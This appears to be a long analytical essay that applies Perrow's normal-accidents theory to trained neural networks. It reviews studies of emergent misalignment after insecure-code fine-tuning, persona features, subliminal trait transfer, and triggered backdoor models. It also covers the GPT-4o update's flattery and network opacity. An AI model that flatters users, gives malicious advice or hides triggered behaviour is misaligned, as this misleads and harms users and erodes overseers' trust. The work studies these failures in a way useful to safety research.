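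Later experiments have made some of the details less certain. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion weights on the same two kinds of data. Between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after ordinary insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 percent after the teaching version, so the protective effect of the teaching requests did not appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment can depend on minor properties of the data. When a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, the effect depended largely on the length of the responses.

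The broad effect seems to be real, however. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out those close to the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so a single percentage leaves out much of the behaviour.

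### Explanations from inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation. They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features that had increased the most, added each one to the original model's activations, and looked for those that made its answers malicious.

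The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was active on the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced the misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features for characters who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss. These features also influence answers on other subjects, so the misalignment spreads to those answers.

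If this is right, a persona feature is a common-mode connection, because it is a single part that affects many behaviours. As with interference on new inputs, nothing in fine-tuning limits side effects outside the fine-tuning data.

Misalignment seems to involve more than one feature. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI reports that other features also weaken when a model is misaligned, and that strengthening some of them makes the model behave well again. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in several models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and evading restrictions became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the identity of an assistant became less active.

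Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning by giving a model the same text twice, with instructions that described the speaker as reckless one time and cautious the other, and recording how the activations differed. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. The removal also prevented the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked what the fine-tuning taught directly and not just the generalization from it.

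Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. Neither merging the separate weight changes nor the greater variety of the data could explain all of the resulting misalignment. This is direct evidence that the sets of training data interacted, although it comes from a single model.

### The case for ordinary generalisation

Training is supposed to change how a model responds to prompts outside its training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation of this kind, and that its spread is predictable. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more malicious answers, with a rank correlation between distance and maliciousness that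 averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

They also dispute the idea of a general evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, distance did not consistently predict the answers. When they took a misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned model and subtracted it from another with the same base model but different training data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations before fine-tuning predict which questions will draw misaligned answers afterwards.

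These results count against any claim that the effect is random, but they don't show that anyone could have foreseen it in February 2025. Distance predicts where misalignment will spread from data already known to cause it, but not that flawed code will lead to praise for dictators in the first place. Generalisation and interaction are also compatible explanations. How a model generalises from training data depends on what it already represents, and Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code had much less effect on GPT-4o mini than on GPT-4o.

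Missing tests also partly explain why such behaviour is unexpected. Someone who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have seen only insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5 percent of the data was bad, while the usual questions still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only at about 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. Measuring the feature could therefore have given an early warning, but only to someone who already knew which feature to measure.

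Emergent misalignment fits Perrow's definition better than the GPT-4o update does. Fine-tuning data combined with structures already in the model, and the outcome surprised experts. The data's only known danger was bad code. Researchers had a partial explanation after about four months, but Domingues and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the reason narrow training generalises so broadly "remains open".

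### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output appears unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

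Neither the student model nor the training data seems dangerous on its own. The student did not favour owls before training, and a person reading the numbers would find nothing about animals. The same method can transmit worse traits. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that violent tendencies passed between models even though the training data contained no reference to violence.

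The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models with different starting weights. They also gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can show. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small adjustment, d, then gives the teacher its trait. For some input, let g be the list of slopes that show how the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the student trains to reduce half the square of this difference, its weights change by

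step = η(g·d)g.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, compare the step with d:

step·d = η(g·d)².

A square cannot be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher's adjustment, whatever the input is about. Take a model with two weights, and let the teacher's adjustment d be (0.1, 0), g be (3, 4) and η be 0.01. The outputs differ by 0.3, and the step is (0.009, 0.012). The student's first weight moves towards the teacher's value. Its second weight also moves, although the teacher's did not, so the student copies the adjustment imprecisely. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in outputs also depends on that initial difference, and the step may take the student towards or away from the teacher's adjustment.

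In the owl experiment, the teacher was given an instruction, with no change to its weights. Blank and colleagues show that this instruction acts much like a steering vector. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from a teacher but kept the instruction, almost nothing passed to the student. Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. In one model, steering could not create a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

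Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared starting point matters. They trained many students under varied settings and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every control student. The last column gives these students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
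|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. This conflicts with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that the student can recover the trait from the numbers only if it inherited the same internal structures as the teacher. The table suggests that unrelated models sometimes develop structures similar enough for a weak effect.

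Part of the hidden signal is also simpler than it looked. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in one family of small models and 5 to 36 percent in another. A developer who had a reason to check could detect such a signal by counting how often each number appears.

Subliminal learning involves an unplanned interaction, although one could call it ordinary imitation because the student's training rewards it for copying the teacher. The developers wanted the student to copy the number sequences, and whether it also copied the teacher's preference depended on how the sequences combined with the student's starting weights. The network's weights are another common-mode connection, because training on one task changes weights that also affect other tasks.

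Of the three cases from 2025, this one is the strongest candidate for a hidden interaction. Inspecting the data does not reveal the trait, and testing the student reveals it only if someone asks the right question. Researchers took about a year to explain the mechanism in detail, and they still dispute parts of the explanation. Blank and colleagues concluded that the effect requires an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but Tang and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent.

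### Interactions during training and while a model runs

In all these cases, the decisive interaction happened during training, when data, rewards and existing weights together determined the new weights. Perrow's accidents, such as Three Mile Island, instead happen while a system is running. The GPT-4o update is more like a plant whose engineers approve several design changes separately and then find that the finished plant runs too hot.

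After training, the unwanted behaviour can occur without any further coincidence. The updated GPT-4o flattered people routinely because the tendency was part of its weights. An investigator who looked only at the finished model could reasonably describe it as a single component with a design fault.

Developers also have more time to deal with interactions during training than plant operators have during an accident. They can delay a release, compare versions or restore an old one, as OpenAI did. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 120 examples of secure code. This slack makes a rapid cascade less likely, but it does not protect people who use a model before anyone notices the problem.

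Some of the interacting elements, such as the reward signal and the collection of code, were also outside the network rather than features or circuits within it. These cases are therefore better evidence that the training process is interactively complex than that the trained network is.

Some of the evidence concerns models while they run. OpenAI found that memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse, which would be an interaction between the model's tendency and a particular user's history. Betley and colleagues trained some models with a trigger, and these models behaved normally until the trigger appeared in a request.

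Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question they put to misaligned models. The tokens did not change the question's meaning, but the average maliciousness of a model's answers varied with the choice of tokens, by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A direction that the researchers fitted to the model's answers on other prompts predicted these changes moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but distance from the training data did not predict them. A meaningless detail of the prompt interacted with a tendency left by training, and a person reading the prompt could not have guessed the result. Because fine-tuning had already made these models misaligned, the experiment does not show how often such interactions occur in ordinary models.

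### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers at Google had warned about interactions in training long before these cases. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue that machine-learning systems mix their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can improve one in isolation. If the values of one input change, the weights that training gives to all the others may change too. They call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a rule that also covers the choice of data, the learning settings and "essentially every other possible tweak".

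They base the rule on experience with working systems and report no experiments testing it. Most of their examples are models that predict something from a list of separate signals, such as which products to show on a web page. But they anticipated several features of the later cases. They warn that a model can influence its own future training data, as happened with the goblins. They also note that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining errors overlap more with the other models' errors.

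The GPT-4o update supports the rule's practical advice against assuming that changes that worked separately will work together. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations and each would need its own trained model. Emergent misalignment supports the rule more strongly, because a change to the code in a model's training data affected its answers about marriage and history. Subliminal learning extends the rule to data that seems to have no relevant content.

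Taken literally, though, the rule is false. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make models malicious, and most animal preferences do not pass easily between unrelated models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that only 7 to 27 percent of features changed during fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the change. Training usually leaves most behaviour roughly as it was, which is why developers can update a model without starting again. But they cannot yet predict which few changes will spread. Early attempts to do so use distance from the training data and the strength of a steering vector, but researchers worked out both measures only after the behaviour had surprised them.

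## Does it matter that nobody designed the parts?

Perrow's account of complex interactions seems to assume that a system has a plan. He writes that these interactions are distinctive because they were "not designed into the system by anybody". How We Learn Reading Room's *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a collection of extracts from his book, shows that he is contrasting them with the planned sequences that make up most of a plant. The phrase applies to a few of a plant's connections, because engineers designed the rest. It applies to every connection in a trained network, since developers choose which neurons connect but not what the connections do.

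If nobody designed a network's parts, one could conclude that every interaction inside it is complex, or that Perrow's idea does not apply because there is no plan for an interaction to depart from. But the developers' expectations, or the functions for which training selected the parts, might count as a plan.

### Is every interaction in a network complex?

When a language model writes "the parents are", a feature for plural nouns raises the score of the plural verb. In the pentagon network, features 1 and 3 together produce a false reading of feature 2. Nobody designed either interaction, but the first is why the model gets its grammar right, and the second is an error that persisted through training because it was rare.

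If an interaction were complex because nobody designed it, every interaction in every trained network would be complex, whether the network had two neurons or billions of weights. That criterion could not distinguish one network from another, or a dangerous connection from a useful one.

Perrow also requires a complex interaction to be hidden or hard to understand in time, and this condition would still separate some interactions from others. But whether a network counts as interactively complex would then depend entirely on this condition. The term would mean only that people find a system hard to follow, and would no longer mean that the system contains links nobody expected.

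Even for plants, Perrow's distinction between complex and linear interactions does not depend on whether someone designed them. He writes that complex interactions may be "unintended ones, or intended but unfamiliar ones". He imagines a designer who makes it possible to bring demineralised water into a reactor's containment building for maintenance. The connection is in the plans, but crews use it so seldom that people may forget it exists. Perrow also calls the falling crane load a linear interaction, although nobody planned it.

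### Does the idea need an engineered plan?

One argument that Perrow's idea does not apply to trained networks is that he wrote about systems people design. *Sudden Unexpected Death and the Mammalian Dive Response*, a physiology article that borrows his theory, notes that accident investigations in such systems rely heavily on blueprints and on the intended function of each component. Someone investigating a trained network has neither for its internal parts.

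Some researchers think networks should be studied more like living things than like machines. In 2020, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher now at Anthropic, and his colleagues compared looking inside networks to the early use of microscopes in biology, and modelled their claims about features and circuits on an early statement of cell theory. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism, because its components take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate. Biologists divide an organism's activity into functions, look for the parts responsible and test them by experiment. Researchers do much the same with networks in ablation studies.

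Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes a broader claim in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He classes neural networks with markets, crystals and evolution as emergent orders, which are systems that become organised without a central organiser. In his view, such systems come from a long search for what works, without a coherent plan, and are almost always inscrutable. The comparison with biology is mainly advice on method and leaves open how much researchers will eventually explain, whereas Ball expects that some of what a network has learned will never have a rational explanation.

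In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader objected that emergent orders adapt to new circumstances, and that a network does so during training but not clearly once it is finished. Ball agreed that "self-adaptive" describes the training, but said the finished network is still an emergent order, "a kind of frozen one", and can adapt somewhat to the text in its prompt.

The objection is sound, and it matters for safety. At the end of *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow suggests that undesigned connections can make a system more resilient. He contrasts a hard-wired grid with a dense web of relationships that continually dissolve and reform, where people can get around a failure by routes that no engineer provided. A market has some of this resilience, because buyers who lose one supplier look for another. Once training ends, a neural network cannot build new connections when something goes wrong,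 and the compensation researchers see after an ablation uses connections that were already there. The network may therefore have the unplanned connections of an emergent order without much of its capacity for repair.

None of this puts networks outside Perrow's theory. His own examples are better evidence of what the theory can cover than papers that stretch it. *Sudden Unexpected Death and the Mammalian Dive Response* applies it to a reflex that evolved without a design and slows a mammal's heart during a dive. *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems* stretches it further, to side effects that come from the design of most technology, and its example of a normal accident is Chernobyl, which Perrow said was not one.

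Perrow's book opens with an everyday example. Someone with a job interview is running late because a housemate left a glass coffee pot on the heat and it cracked, so they had to make coffee another way. They rush out and leave their keys inside. They have lent the spare key to a friend, the neighbour's car has a broken generator, and the buses are not running, so they miss the interview. Nobody designed this system, yet Perrow blames the accident on the way its parts interacted. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that complex interactions baffle people who act on "our own designs of a world that we expected to exist". A design in this sense is a person's picture of how things are connected, and it need not come from an engineer.

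### Systems that Perrow classified without a complete design

Perrow's chart of systems includes several that nobody designed as a whole or in detail. Gene splicing, which he labels "DNA", is the closest to a trained network, because scientists make a planned change to an organism that nobody designed. They use enzymes to cut DNA, join the pieces to a carrier that can copy itself, and insert the result into a host. Bacteria altered in this way have produced human growth hormone.

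Perrow places DNA among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Potions for Muggles (2020), an academic's blog, explains that he groups it with nuclear and chemical plants because all three transform materials by processes that people can describe but not really understand. The main danger Perrow discusses was hypothetical. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, had warned the biochemist Paul Berg about creating a hybrid of unknown infectivity that might survive in humans.

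Fine-tuning resembles gene splicing in this respect. Developers choose the new data, but it acts on structures that no one planned, so the effects can be far from what they intended. For example, a model that learned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice.

The chart classes universities as complex but loosely coupled. They have departments and timetables, but no one plans how an idea from one laboratory will affect work in another. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that universities value unexpected interactions, vocational schools value them less, and a business school teaching typing does not value them at all. An unplanned interaction is therefore not necessarily a fault. The sharing of neurons between computer code and mathematics, for example, may be useful.

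Perrow is less consistent about marine transport. How We Learn Reading Room's list of the systems in his chart puts marine transport with dams, among the linear, tightly coupled systems, though it notes that a list loses the chart's spatial information. A redrawn chart in Uptime Institute's *Solving the Issue of Complex Systems Failure* (2023) also seems to put marine transport with dams. But *Accidents, Normal* names it among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Perrow may have thought of it as a borderline case. He writes that pressure to save time moved the *Torrey Canyon*'s voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled part of the chart. The captain had taken a short cut through the Scilly Islands to catch a tide, and the tanker spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

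An accident on another tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, involved connections that nobody had designed. The ship scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place, and they gave its depth for a season when the river was higher. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The water that the crew sprayed on the fire spread the oil. Shipbuilders had designed both rooms, but nobody had designed the wreck or the path that the oil took.

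Even a fully engineered plant can outgrow its design. Perrow's second edition quotes Berniker's finding that the largest and most complex refineries in a sample were also the oldest, at 70 years. Engineers presumably planned each change, but they had been adding, linking and replacing processes for much longer than any worker there could remember, and no plan covered the whole refinery any more.

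Perrow calls an accident an "eco-system" accident when the system turns out to be wider than people had thought, and he applies the idea to earthquakes as well as toxic waste. Near Denver, the US Army disposed of contaminated water by forcing it down a well two miles deep. The water widened old cracks and let the rocks slide, and six weeks later a series of earthquakes began in an area that had not had one for 81 years. At Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, an oil rig drilled into a salt mine under the lake, and the lake drained away in seven hours. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* notes that the operators of the different parts understood none of the links between them.

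But Perrow counted the toxic waste at Love Canal and the release of dioxin at Seveso as component failure accidents rather than eco-system accidents. Nobody had designed the soil at Love Canal or the wind at Seveso, any more than the rocks under Denver. The difference was that the company that buried the waste knew it was dangerous, and the owner of the Seveso plant knew that its process produced dioxin. In an eco-system accident, the link is unexpected and often hard to trace even afterwards.

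Perrow's idea can therefore cover parts that nobody designed, as long as people have expectations about the system. His examples all involve a human project with an intended effect, such as a well, a voyage or a splice, and a trained network is also a project of this kind.

### What the developers expected

Developers' expectations are the most direct replacement for an engineering plan. Developers may write some of their expectations in a specification, and researchers can record others before an experiment, as the survey on emergent misalignment did. By this standard, an interaction is unplanned if it makes the model behave in a way its developers did not expect.

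However, a model's developers may never have considered whether it would prefer owls. Judging by Perrow's examples, that still counts as not expecting the preference, since the tanker's crew had probably never considered how oil might reach the engine room. But nobody foresees the exact wording of a model's answers either, and it would be absurd to call every sentence an unplanned interaction. We therefore have to compare the kind of behaviour developers expected with the kind that occurred. Developers expect a poem when a user asks for one, even if they could not have predicted any of its lines.

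These expectations also have a more serious limit. Like a specification, they cover the model's behaviour and not its features, so they cannot show which interactions between features are unplanned. A model might also reach an expected answer through a strange combination of features, and nobody would notice until the same combination gave a wrong answer elsewhere.

### What training selected the parts to do

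Philosophers of biology face a similar problem, because they want to say what a heart is for without assuming that somebody designed it. On the selected-effects account, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In an influential forerunner of this account, Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied functions to the history of selection.

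A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function, because hearts persisted through evolution by moving blood around the body. The sound is a by-product, even if a doctor finds it useful. On this account, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it counts as malfunctioning.

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a rival account that does not depend on history. He defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system that a researcher wants to explain. Ablation reveals such functions because it shows what a part does now, not why it is there. But Cummins's account cannot easily distinguish planned from unplanned interactions. The false reading in the pentagon contributes to the network's capacity to make certain errors, so it too could have a function.

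The selected-effects account draws the distinction, but it is not straightforward to apply to training. Natural selection acts on a population of actual organisms that live and die, whereas gradient descent works on one network and uses slopes to estimate what a slightly different network would have done. Justin Garson has extended the account beyond evolution to processes such as the selection of connections in the brain, but he requires that real items compete and that some persist at the expense of others. It is doubtful that gradient descent meets this condition.

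Wright's formula is less demanding, and it fits training well. A plural feature exists because it helped the model predict verbs, and its presence still improves those predictions. Why the parts have their effects matters when deciding whether an interaction is unplanned, but whether a rival network ever existed seems less important.

It can still be hard to tell what a part was selected for. Some of a network's structure may be left over from its random starting weights, and some may be a side effect of changes that were useful for another reason. Researchers could look for evidence in copies of the network saved during training. If a connection grew stronger while it was lowering the loss, that would suggest it has a function. A connection that was present from the start and never affected the loss would not have one.

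The table applies both standards to four interactions from the evidence so far.

| Interaction | Did training select it? | Did developers expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A plural feature leads to a plural verb | Yes | They expected correct grammar |
| The same neurons serve code and mathematics | Probably | Probably not |
| Reward signals together favour flattery | Yes, if OpenAI's explanation is right | No, though they knew of the risk |
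| Two features cause a false reading of a third | No, it is a by-product | No |

A useful criterion should give a mixture of answers, and the two new standards do so for the four interactions. If the absence of an engineered design were enough to make an interaction unplanned, all four would be unplanned. If a plan had to be an engineer's drawing, the question of whether an interaction was planned would not apply to any of them.

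Flattery counts as a problem only when judged by the developers' expectations. Training produced what the reward signals favoured, so nothing unplanned happened by the selected-effects standard. For the false reading, the function of each feature is more informative, because developers seldom have expectations about individual features. It therefore makes sense to judge the whole model's behaviour by what its developers expected, and the interactions between its parts by what training selected those parts to do.

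### Connections that training has already tried

Training still counts against calling networks interactively complex, because it sends signals through their connections over vast amounts of data, and gradient descent weakens many of the harmful ones. The dangerous connections in a plant or an aircraft, like the one behind the airliner's coffee maker, often lie unused until the accident, so nobody has a chance to learn about them.

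For a weight that connects one neuron to another, the slope that guides training is

slope = average of (a × δ).

Here a is the activation of the sending neuron, and δ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the total entering the receiving neuron increased. Suppose a is 2 and δ is 0.5 in one example out of 1,000, and their product is zero in all the others. The slope is then 0.001, and training lowers the weight a little. No operator could test every pipe and wire in a power plant that often, or adjust each one after every test.

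The formula also shows a limit of this testing. If the sending neuron is inactive in every example where the receiving neuron affects the loss, all the products are zero, so the slope is zero and does not change the weight. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually remove such a connection. But when the directions of two useful features overlap, the connection between them is not a separate weight, so it cannot shrink on its own.

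Combinations of several features are even less likely to have occurred in training. Suppose the training text has 10 trillion tokens, and each of three rare features is present in one token out of a million, independently of the others. Any two of them would occur together about ten times, but the chance that all three occurred together even once would be about one in 100,000. Real features are not independent, so related ones occur together far more often than this, though some unrelated ones may do so even less often. Each pair may therefore have been harmless in training, but all three could still cause harm when they first occur together, just as two reward signals that are harmless separately can favour flattery when combined.

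Olah has suggested, in a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, that the vast majority of a network's features may be very rare and that researchers may be unable to identify the rarest. If so, the combinations of features that occurred least often in training are also the ones that researchers are least able to examine.

Long practice can fail to reveal a dangerous combination in human organisations too. Perrow describes Scott Snook's study of an incident in which American fighters shot down two helicopters over northern Iraq. The various crews had departed from written procedures in small ways that saved effort or solved minor problems, and operations had run safely every day for more than three years. *Accidents, Normal* puts the record at one disaster in over 1,000 sorties. The crews kept these habits because they worked, much as training preserves weights that lower the loss, and the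 habits had not combined fatally before.

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the internet, failed in a similar way on an unusual input. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, the model classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook write that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this error, but that it was easy to explain once researchers had found neurons that respond to both images and text. These neurons were probably useful in training, where a picture containing a word often shows the thing the word names, but here a familiar object had the wrong label.

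The CLIP error came from an unfamiliar combination that was not well hidden. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see the label and guess what happened. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a system with similar weaknesses scanning for weapons at an airport. An operator who saw only that system's result would not have this clue.

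## Is opacity a different property from interactive complexity?

An airport operator who sees only a scanner's result has to treat the network inside it as a black box, without knowing how it produced that result. A system is opaque if even someone who can inspect all of it can't explain why it behaves as it does. It can be opaque for reasons that have little to do with how its parts interact, but several writers on AI safety take opacity as evidence that Perrow's theory applies to AI.

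### From black box to complex system

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, describes complex systems as those with many interlocking parts, "black-boxed" processing units or hidden interactions. Maas counts AI systems as complex because many of their algorithms are black boxes. Maas adds that software almost always contains bugs, that nobody can formally prove how a machine-learning network will behave, and that tests in simulation cannot cover every real-world situation.

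Most of these points concern what people know about a network, and much of the argument depends on the word "or" in Maas's description. Because of that "or", any system containing a sealed unit would count as complex, even if the unit had only one moving part. Perrow's definition requires an interaction that is unplanned or unfamiliar, and also hidden or hard to understand.

Maas also argues that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures, because it can be unclear whether an error came from a faulty sensor, biased training data, a hostile input or a virus. Perrow used the term differently. The Ohio University notes on *Normal Accidents* give the example of a heat exchanger that serves two subsystems, so that its failure disrupts both at once. Networks do have common-mode connections, such as the neuron that contributes "John" to two unrelated answers, but researchers found that neuron by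 experiment and could not have inferred it from the difficulty of tracing errors.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that deep networks have "unknown complexity" because people cannot directly interpret the outcome for unseen inputs. Unknown complexity could be low or high. Yet they also call today's AI systems highly complex, citing GPT-3's size and the difficulty of controlling its output or understanding its inner workings.

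Their comparison of old and new translation software is a better argument. Older programs worked in stages, such as labelling each word's part of speech, choosing a translation and adding the right endings. Programmers could check each stage and catch an error before it spread. A single network now does the whole job without such checkpoints.

This argument is about how the system is built as well as what people know about it. Without checkpoints, an error can travel further before anyone notices, but it does not follow that errors combine. Bianchi and colleagues mention a translation system that turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which led to an innocent man's arrest. The system may have made one simple mistake, or several of its features may have combined wrongly, and either could happen in a system without checkpoints.

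Opacity does support a more modest inference. If a network's parts interact in unplanned ways, opacity makes it likely that people will not understand those interactions in time. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue similarly in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that AI components make a system less comprehensible and so lead to more normal accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites Maas and Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems such as general-purpose AI. But someone still has to show that the unplanned interactions exist, and neither paper bases its argument on measurements of interactions inside a network.

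### What Perrow wrote about limited understanding

Perrow counted two forms of opacity, indirect information and limited understanding, among his eight marks of a complex system. He attributed the poor understanding of processes in some industries to the fact that they transform materials, through chemical reactions or nuclear fission, rather than assembling or shaping them. Workers can't watch a reaction inside a sealed vessel the way they can watch a door go onto a car. Engineers have developed some of these processes by trial and error. Perrow writes of such systems that "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why" (reproduced by How We Learn Reading Room), which also fairly describes training a neural network.

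In one of Perrow's cases, limited understanding contributed to an accident at a chemical plant. During start-up, operators had to reduce the pressure of the fuel gas that heated a reformer, a unit in which gases react at high temperature. The written procedure was based on the assumption that changing the pressure would directly change the temperature of the gas leaving the reformer. The plant's engineers later learned that this did not happen at every pressure. When there was more fuel than the air supply could burn, the surplus passed unburned into another section, and the exit temperature did not change. An operator who watched only that temperature could easily misjudge the pressure.

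Besides the missing knowledge, Perrow lists stuck louvers, a badly chosen fan speed and an unexpected effect of an auxiliary boiler as contributors. In his theory, limited understanding makes complex interactions more likely and harder to handle, but it is distinct from the interactions themselves.

### Hidden states and missing explanations

At Three Mile Island, the operators did not know, for example, the position of the relief valve or the water level in the core. The events baffled even the manufacturer's experts at the site. Perrow wrote in 1981 that in such accidents, people generally recognise an operator's action as an error only after they understand the accident's logic.

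Investigators worked out that logic fairly quickly. A presidential commission published its account in October 1979, seven months after the accident, although nobody saw the damaged core until engineers lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982. The investigators could explain the accident without seeing the core because they knew what each part of the plant was for and how water and steam behave under pressure.

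Someone investigating a neural network has the opposite problem. They can read every number in it but may still be unable to explain its behavior long afterwards. For example, researchers can explain emergent misalignment only in part.

In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The Three Mile Island reactor was opaque to its operators in March 1979 but much less so to investigators by October. Nobody has shown whether large networks are essentially opaque to humans or whether researchers only need more time and better methods.

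In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or machine learning may produce a model too large and too unlike human reasoning for even a skilled reader to follow. Publishing the weights removes the first source, and teaching people can remove the second. The third is the one at issue here, and it remains even for an expert with full access.

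In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished between knowledge of a program's algorithm, knowledge of the code that implements it, and knowledge of a particular run on a particular machine. Engineers have the code for a neural network and can record any run in full, but they lack an account of the algorithm the network has learned. The operators at Three Mile Island were in nearly the reverse position, because they had the plant's design but did not know what was happening in the plant during the accident.

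In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) divides opacity about the algorithm into two kinds. A network is "inference-opaque" if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is "training-opaque" if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. Both kinds can occur in systems whose parts do not interact.

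### Opacity without interaction

Søgaard examines five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of neural networks: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, internal variables with no fixed meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order. He adds each property to a model that people generally find transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He concludes that only size is enough to cause inference-opacity and only order-dependent training is enough to cause training-opacity.

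His example of opacity through size is a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that can sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. It counts how often each word appears in each kind of review and treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. In a simplified form, its calculation is

odds of positive = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Each ratio is the word's frequency in positive reviews divided by its frequency in negative ones. Suppose the starting odds are even, "charming" is four times as common in positive reviews, and "dull" is twice as common in negative ones. A review that contains both words has odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, of being positive. Removing "charming" divides the odds by four, whatever other words the review contains. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the interaction between any two words is exactly zero.

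Søgaard argues that such a model is still opaque if it is large enough. For a review of 100 words, someone can explain that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones, but if thousands of words affect the result, nobody can keep all the reasons in mind.

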